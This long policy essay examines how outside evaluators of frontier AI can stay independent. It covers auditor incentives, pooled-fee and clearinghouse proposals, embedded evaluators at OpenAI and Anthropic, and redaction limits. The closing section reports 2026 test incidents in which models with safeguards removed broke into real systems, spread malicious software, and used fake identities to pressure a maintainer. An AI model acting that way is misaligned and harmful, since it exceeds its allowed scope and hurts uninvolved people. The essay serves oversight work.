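Shared beliefs don't always make an evaluator lenient, since a person who fears that AI could kill everyone may judge a developer more harshly than a stranger would. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht worries that evaluators have an incentive to exaggerate, because alarming findings do well in the press and on social media, while results about how likely a model is to misbehave are harder to communicate. He also notes that the same funders often support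 both evaluators and the groups that lobby for laws requiring evaluations, so sceptics can accuse the lobbyists of creating work for their friends.

Shared views are more likely to affect which questions evaluators ask. If every biology team assumes that the main danger is a lone beginner, nobody may test what a trained chemist could do. Conflict-of-interest forms won't reveal this, since the evaluators have no financial reason to overlook the chemist.

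*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and three colleagues, calls for evaluators who have no preferred finding. They accept that evaluators can have values and opinions, as long as these don't decide the result in advance, and admit that nobody yet knows how to measure political or ideological conflicts well. Hiring several evaluators with different backgrounds is probably more realistic than finding one with no assumptions. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends this in its letter and also wants evaluators to report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.

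### Four hard cases

Suppose a non-profit takes no fees from a developer but gets free credits to use the developer's models. The credits are worth money, but if the non-profit uses them only to run the test, they are less of a temptation than a grant that could pay salaries. They matter more if the non-profit also uses them for other research, because the developer could then hurt it by cutting them off. Getting all the credits before the test begins would remove most of the pressure, at least until the next test.

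Anthropic is working with the consultancy Accenture as well as with METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. A big consultancy can survive losing one client, so it may depend less on the developer's money than a small non-profit does. But if it also advises the developer, or helps other companies install the developer's products, a harsh report could cost it far more than the evaluation fee.

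The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to bar evaluators from selling advice or repair work to the companies they evaluate. An evaluator paid to fix the faults it finds might have a reason to find too many.

**Former employees of the developer** know where to look and can tell when an answer is evasive. They may also hold shares, have close friends on the team under review, or hope to return. Some may be biased against the company, particularly if they resigned in protest. Shares are the simplest problem to fix, because the person can sell them or stay off the project. A four-year ban on all former staff would exclude many qualified evaluators, since few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked at a frontier company. Disclosing the old job and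 keeping people away from anything they helped build would deal with the worst conflicts while excluding fewer people.

**A contractor to a national institute.** A contractor paid by AISI depends on AISI for money rather than on the developer. But AISI needs the developer's goodwill to get access, so the developer could still have some indirect influence over the contractor. The contractor might also take on the government's political interests, such as a preference for publishing bad news about foreign models. If it also has commercial contracts with developers, public money doesn't remove the conflicts of interest they create. The contractor would be more independent if its contract let it publish its methods and findings, except dangerous details, even when AISI disagreed.

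### When the client chooses and pays

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they sold. If one agency refused to give a bundle of loans the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another that would. Agencies therefore gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on them. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost much of their value and were downgraded. Securities rating had the lowest criticality score of the nine regimes compared by Stein and colleagues, so even an apparently routine assessment can go badly wrong if clients choose the assessor.

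Applied to AI, the argument is that developers prefer a favourable evaluation and can choose among several evaluators, who want to be hired again. The people who rely on the result can't easily tell whether it is too generous. Even without bribes, lenient evaluators get more work, and strict ones become more lenient or lose business.

Concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep an evaluator independent, even if that reputation is worth more than any single fee. The rating agencies had reputations to protect too, but their mistakes took years to become obvious, and by then they had collected the fees. Reputation is probably a better safeguard for black-box tests, which other people can repeat soon after a model's release. It offers much less protection when an evaluator reviews a company's internal systems and nobody else can check its work.

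Another difference from credit ratings is that AI developers currently have less to gain from a generous evaluation. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks had a strong reason to shop around for a top rating. So far, few laws attach consequences to an AI evaluation. As laws begin to require audits, a good report will become more valuable, and evaluators will face more pressure to give one.

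### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can help comes from India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator.

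The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of negotiating a price with the factory.
3. A separate technical team went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
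4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the second team.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' reported readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from more honest firms joining the new system.

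The factories also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the old system, a modest improvement relative to the differences between factories. The worst polluters, which risked the heaviest penalties from the regulator, made the largest reductions.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the main result can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the repeat checks, for example, and central payment might have failed if the fee had been too low to cover a proper audit. A government that copied only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same result.

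### Which features carry over to AI

| Feature | Pollution audits in Gujarat | Evaluations of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor before any reform | The factory | Usually the developer |
| What the auditor measures | Amounts of pollutants, with legal limits | Often a judgement about risk, without an agreed limit |
| Repeat checks | A second team can take the same measurement | Easy for automated tests of a fixed model, hard for laboratory trials or reviews of internal use |
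| Supply of auditors | Enough similar firms to assign at random | Few groups, with different specialities |
| Number of clients | Hundreds of factories | A handful of developers |
| Consequence of a bad report | The regulator can punish the factory | Depends on the country, and often none |

Separating the auditor's income from the client's choice applies best to AI testing, because an AI developer has the same reason as a factory to prefer a lenient auditor. Repeat checks would work well for some AI tests. For example, a second team could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's automated hacking tests if the developer kept the exact model and settings available. Repeating a laboratory trial like Active Site's is much less practical, but a second team could still recheck the grading and statistics.

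The bonus for accuracy is harder to copy because, in Gujarat, the researchers could check each reading against a second team's measurements. Nobody has an equivalent measurement of the chance that a new model will help someone build a weapon. Rewarding evaluators for agreeing with each other could make the monoculture worse, since they would be safest giving the answer everybody expects.

The Gujarat auditors could measure pollution correctly but often misreported it. An honest AI evaluator may still fail to find out what a model can do. Better incentives would encourage AI evaluators to try harder, but would probably remove a smaller share of the errors than they did in Gujarat.

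The experiment also depended on a regulator that could punish factories. Without consequences for developers, more truthful reports from assigned evaluators would better inform the public but might not make the models safer.

### Pooled fees and an administrator who assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI that shares several features with the Gujarat experiment. Companies would still pay for evaluations, since they create the risk and profit from the products, but they would no longer choose their evaluators.

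1. A law requires companies to pay into a common fund in advance. The fees depend on the expected work, with a sliding scale for companies of different sizes.
2. A supervising body decides which evaluators are qualified. A fund administrator, which sits within that body but has separate governance, handles the money. Companies and evaluators have no role in governing the administrator.
3. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that covers the question, the methods and the evidence they need.
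4. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict, rejects plans that aren't good enough. It compares prices only among the remaining ones. If several evaluators qualify, they can take turns or compete.
5. The company can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't pick a replacement.
6. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering evidence that others can inspect. It never needs to see the findings, and the evaluator earns no more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults.

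Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating tests, investigating incidents and checking whether repairs worked. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that spending. Another part would pay for training, shared methods and new evaluators, which could ease the shortage of qualified people.

Assignment under this proposal is less random than in Gujarat. That makes sense when a job needs a virologist and only some evaluators have one, but it gives the committee discretion that companies could try to influence. When two or more evaluators are equally suitable, a lottery would be simpler and harder to manipulate than a committee vote.

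An evaluator's funding also has to be compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues compare the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Public companies must pay an annual fee to fund the accounting board and face legal action if they refuse. Meta's board is funded through a trust that Meta set up with an initial $130 million over six years. Because of the trust, Meta doesn't pay board members directly, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money.

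An earlier proposal had a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggested that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund started by the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators would depend on the industry as a whole instead of a single company, so if most companies disliked a certain kind of test, they could together stop funding it.

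### An opt-in clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that the US government create a clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between developers and evaluators. Companies that opted in would pay fees to fund accredited auditors. The clearinghouse would supervise the auditors and assign one to each audit, so participating companies couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

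Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer that private auditors do the work under government oversight, partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical experts. The clearinghouse would still be a federal body, so its rules would have to protect individual assignments from political pressure.

The main difference from the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues is that companies could choose whether to pay. An opt-in system is much easier to start, because careful developers could join before Congress agreed on a requirement for all developers. But developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to join, and a member could leave after a bad report.

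Two rules would reduce these problems. Companies could commit to several years of fees when they join, so leaving early wouldn't save them money. The clearinghouse could also publish who had joined and left, which would make a sudden departure awkward to explain. Neither rule would bring in a company that never wanted to take part. If the government, insurers or large customers began to insist on clearinghouse audits, staying out could become so expensive that companies would have little real choice about joining.

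### Scarce evaluators and lost knowledge

A neutral administrator can only choose among evaluators able to do the work. Suppose four groups can run a serious biology trial, but one sells advice to the developer and another has just hired two of the developer's former staff. Strict independence rules would exclude both. If one of the remaining two is busy, the administrator has only one group to assign, and the developer can guess which it will be.

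Because skilled evaluators are scarce, independence rules should be strict about the conflicts of interest that people can easily avoid. Rules against holding equity in the developer, accepting payment for a particular result, or discussing a job with the developer during an evaluation exclude very few skilled people for long. A ban on anyone who has ever worked for a frontier company would exclude many of them permanently.

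Regularly changing evaluators also wastes knowledge. An embedded team might spend months learning how a developer monitors its AI agents and which records are reliable. If the administrator replaced the team every year, the developer would always face newcomers, who are easier to mislead. But if the same team stays indefinitely, its members make friends with the people they are checking and start to depend on the contract.

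A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could neither end early nor renew, would be a reasonable compromise. The team would have time to learn the systems, and being agreeable wouldn't win it a longer contract. Some members might still hope for a job with the developer, so the contract would also need a rule on discussing jobs.

Another objection is that assigning evaluators this way could be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues cite a count showing that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If each release needed new bids, a committee decision and time for the company to object, the assignment could take as long as the test. The administrator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to a developer, or to one type of risk, before anyone knew which models were coming, and reserve full bidding for unusual jobs.

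None of these arrangements would make a developer hand over the information an evaluator needs. A company that can't choose its evaluator may even become less helpful, since it has less reason to trust the one it is given. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator settle disputes over access and an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The second measure is especially important because a developer could otherwise withhold a damaging record and still receive a clean report.

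## How much access evaluators get and what they may publish

Outside evaluators depend on developers for their evidence, even when developers can't bribe or threaten them. Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished or nearly finished model remotely, shortly before its release. Developers have begun to let a few evaluators work inside their companies, under contracts that limit what the evaluators can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

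### What tests of a finished model miss

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model leaves out some of the most serious risks. A model that works against its developer could do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Testing the finished model also can't show how well the company controls it. If two developers used identical models, but one monitored all its AI agents and the other only some, an evaluator who queried both models would get the same results.

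Apollo Research points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, because it arose much earlier in development.

Evaluators cannot check every claim by querying a model. To find out whether training rewarded the model for deceiving people, they have to examine the training data and how the developer scored the model's answers. They also have to see a monitoring system's alarms and talk to the staff to find out whether staff review those alarms.

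Evaluators working inside companies have found problems that they would probably have missed from outside. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, one of which METR thought would be very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a similar three-week exercise.

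Evaluators who work on site may still get incomplete evidence. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. They reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message board entries. That was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They couldn't query the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the investigated agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. If evaluators find no sign of a behaviour in records like these, they can conclude only that it doesn't appear in the surviving records.

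### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence, so readers need to know how much the auditors saw. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

| Level | Access and trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | Best current practice |
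| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A fuller picture of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Risks across the company, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check whether the company is deceiving the auditor | That there is no deception serious enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

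The levels describe how much confidence an audit warrants, not how safe the developer is. An AAL-2 audit could find good evidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

Higher levels require more kinds of access. Depending on the audit, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training process, and the company's use of computing power and governance records. Auditors would also need more time, since examining a whole company takes longer than testing one system.

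Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions will become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and each finding to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true. Auditors could periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance, repeat the review after a major release or incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily.

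METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), shows the limits of relying on a company's word. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, but METR still had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith. METR also thought its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

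### The promises of September 2026

Embedded evaluation is the main attempt so far to get beyond this reliance on trust. In September 2026, as the Hugging Face incident drew public attention to the risks of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an ongoing arrangement and wanted the evaluators to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

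Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin, the company wanted several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, depending on their expertise. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety cases, and whether training rewarded deception.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the pledges but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

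OpenAI also made commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its November programme as fulfilling those commitments, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord. The pledge is a separate promise, though, and OpenAI could still break it.

### Seven design questions

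"Employee-like access" could mean many things, since a company's employees don't all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues break it down into seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what the agents can do, the model's alignment | At least these three |
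| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
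| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body |

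The recommendation on gathering information defines "employee-like" access as the same access that the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers have. Evaluators could also ask for anything else, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing. This would make it harder for a developer to limit an investigation by leaving an awkward document off the original list.

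Developers have good reason to worry that evaluators with this much access might overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn methods valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, separate workspaces and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. American law similarly bars some senior bank examiners from accepting paid work from a bank for a year after supervising it.

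For sensitive material, on-site work can be safer than remote access because the developer doesn't have to send credentials or data over the internet. Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

The legal risks are harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court made the bank hand over a report by its own security consultant. An AI developer might fear that an evaluator's notes would end up in a lawsuit in the same way. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing them.

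To reassure developers, Charnock and colleagues suggest exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. These clauses could undermine the evaluations, because a developer could withdraw whenever the findings were bad, leaving published reports mostly favourable. If a contract has to include such a clause, it should at least let the evaluator announce that the developer used it.

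Charnock and colleagues propose a much better rule on redaction. The developer would see the report before publication and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redacted material affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish a response saying which recommendations it would adopt and how.

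### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Their jobs differ considerably.

| Assessor | Main question | Material it can use | Control over the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some researchers | Tests four set claims in two stages |
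| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | The models' internal workings | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss bad behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Sets its own priorities within the run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Can request more access, but OpenAI decides |

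Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward, so letting METR look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run is valuable. METR and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Unlike the others, Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, who will use them to improve safety, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation rather than a check on OpenAI's claims.

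Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with OpenAI approving each person Transluce sends. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce but is covering the computing costs.

Both groups must let OpenAI request redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in October also came out with parts missing. The mix of evidence and explanation that readers get differs across the three cases.

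| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | An assessment of how much AI is speeding up research | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations | A report on released models only |
| What the company can remove, or did remove | Evidence that Anthropic said could help other developers move faster | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
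| What the evaluator can say, or did say, about the gaps | Most of the evidence it found most informative is missing | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

A developer loses little by giving evaluators the right to describe these limits, and the descriptions help readers a lot. If Transluce asks for the records of a training run and OpenAI says no, the public won't see the records but will know that OpenAI refused. A company that expects its refusals to become public has a reason to refuse less often.

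A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal models, which only OpenAI's staff use, although it can examine at least one. Internal use is one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, so the public report may leave out the most important findings. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety decisions, will receive the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. The committee could act on a finding about an internal model, but outsiders wouldn't know whether it had.

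Apollo Research's terms similarly limit what it can publish from interviews with OpenAI staff. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo Research can't publish anything based on that conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the claim or Apollo Research establishes it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

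This rule sensibly guards against staff errors and rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a veto over anything that only its staff know. A fairer rule would let evaluators report what staff told them, mark it as unconfirmed and print OpenAI's reply beside it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

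NPR also reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who is worried about a safety problem but afraid of their manager therefore can't privately tell the evaluators working in the same building.

Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with the critics about the label and says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations.

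Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

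Starting small is reasonable when a company has little experience of giving outsiders access, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. But OpenAI could have called the programme a first step towards employee-like access from the beginning. Altman's pledge in September, which remains unfulfilled for now, did not say that access would come in stages.

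Charnock and colleagues' recommendations are a more useful test than the word "employee", and OpenAI does fairly well on some of them. Apollo Research will publish two reports from a four-month stay, which is close to the recommended pace. Apollo can also explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and Transluce has a way to reach the board.

The programme does worse on duration and scope. None of the announced assessments is continuous, and none focuses on the limits on what agents can reach, which failed in the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues would give evaluators access to staff by matching them with employees who do similar work. That would presumably include access to the Slack channels where OpenAI's safety staff discuss the systems under review, but it wouldn't require opening all of the company's Slack, which contains plenty of private and irrelevant material.

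OpenAI's pilots probably fall between the first two assurance levels. The assessors will see much more non-public material than most outsiders have before, but each has a narrow subject, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Even together, the pilots won't cover the whole company.

Four separate contracts also leave gaps between the assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, while METR will examine one training run. If each finds only part of a pattern, neither may recognise it. The contracts should therefore let them share confidential evidence with each other before they publish.

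### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since 2025, and these reviews show how the two have handled confidential evidence over time. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February report, on the danger of AI automating research. It released both the original review and a version updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

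For each major claim, METR asked whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. The answers can differ because a reviewer might agree with a claim based on something it saw in private, even if the public report gave readers little reason to believe it.

METR had seen some unpublished evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report. A favourable verdict on the reasoning therefore did not cover the omissions, though a reader could easily assume it did.

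METR sometimes needs permission to publish what it learned. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, it wrote private reports for each of the four companies, then wrote the public version after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. This let METR compare companies that would not have shown each other their data, but readers saw only what the companies were all willing to release.

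### What readers can check in the November assessment

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. It used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

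METR also reviewed the matching section of Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated the acceleration. NPR reports that the finding worried many people in the field because AI that speeds up its own development could leave much less time to notice and fix problems.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, because a detailed account of how AI makes Anthropic's researchers faster could show competitors how to do the same, and faster competitors would add to the danger METR was assessing. But the same details would let readers judge whether METR's estimate was right.

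Outsiders can check some parts of the assessment better than others:

- **The overall pace.** Anyone can plot the scores of Anthropic's released models over time and see whether they have been rising faster. This is only a rough check, because the company's internal models are ahead of its public ones.
- **The criticism of the August report.** A reader can compare Anthropic's published wording with METR's review of it, and judge whether the report gave a weaker impression than METR's estimate.
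- **The cause.** Public scores can't show how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from extra computing power or better ideas. That requires internal records of how Anthropic's staff work, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

The claim that Anthropic's models are improving faster therefore deserves more confidence than the claim that AI is the main reason. Because of the redactions, others can't test much of METR's explanation and have to take it as expert opinion, though it may still be correct.

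Outsiders have some reason to trust METR's opinion. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic, which had given it access, so Anthropic evidently didn't control the conclusion. If Anthropic had wanted to hide bad news, removing the estimate would have helped more than removing the evidence for it. But outsiders can't tell whether the missing evidence was as strong as METR thought, or whether another evaluator would have interpreted it differently.

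Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing therefore supports METR's conclusion about the direction of change but doesn't confirm the estimate of a doubling. A company about to sell shares may also be happy for investors to think its research is speeding up.

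A second expert review of the unredacted evidence would help more than another public statement. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers. That is a good reason to keep it from OpenAI or Google, but a much weaker one to keep it from a regulator or another evaluator that can keep it confidential and doesn't develop AI models.

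## Responsibility when a test causes harm

To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators often need a version without its usual safeguards. If that model can reach the outside world, it may attack people who never agreed to take part in a test. This happened several times in 2026.

Someone has to confine the model to the systems it is meant to attack, and someone has to watch the test and stop it if the model goes further. If the model reaches real systems, someone has to tell the people affected, who may not have noticed. When a developer supplies the model, an outside firm builds the test environment and a national institute runs the test, each can easily assume that another is handling these duties.

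### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in September. All four happened in environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate case, from the institute's own testing in July.

| | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's incident |
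|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the models | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Who ran the environment | Irregular | AISI |
| Internet access | On by mistake | On deliberately |
| Filters against hacking | Off deliberately | Off deliberately |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, searching old records in July and August | AISI's security team, on 28 July |
| Who told those affected | Anthropic, starting on 27 July | AISI, with GitHub's help |
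| When the public learned | 30 July and 9 September | 4 August |
| What changed | Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, then set conditions for resuming them | AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October |

In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but didn't list the systems that were off limits. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew the connection was open. One model got into a real company's database because the company's web address matched the name of the fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. A third model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real.

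Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days, the earliest from April. Neither of the two victims it could initially reach had detected the break-ins.

That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR to review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. But by September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and pursued their task recklessly.

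Irregular published its own account in mid-August, after its customers' disclosures. EDRM (2026) reports that Irregular's environments were also behind an incident that Meta disclosed, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's models were involved too.

Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts don't fully agree. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular also doesn't think the attack on the company with the matching address reveals anything notable about a particular model's behaviour. Anthropic now calls that model reckless because it recognised the company was real and attacked anyway. Irregular has an interest in reassuring its customers, just as Anthropic had an interest in its milder explanation in July. An outside investigator with access to both companies'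 records would be better placed to settle these differences. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

AISI's incident happened while it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

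AISI had allowed internet access partly so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct prompts.

### Who should contain, stop and tell

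Whoever builds the test environment is best placed to isolate it, but the organisation that starts the test should check that isolation and sign off on it. An institute running a test in an outside firm's environment should therefore confirm that the connections are closed, and the developer can refuse to supply the model until the institute has done so. Anthropic now takes roughly this approach in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision and to confirm that the task has a solution.

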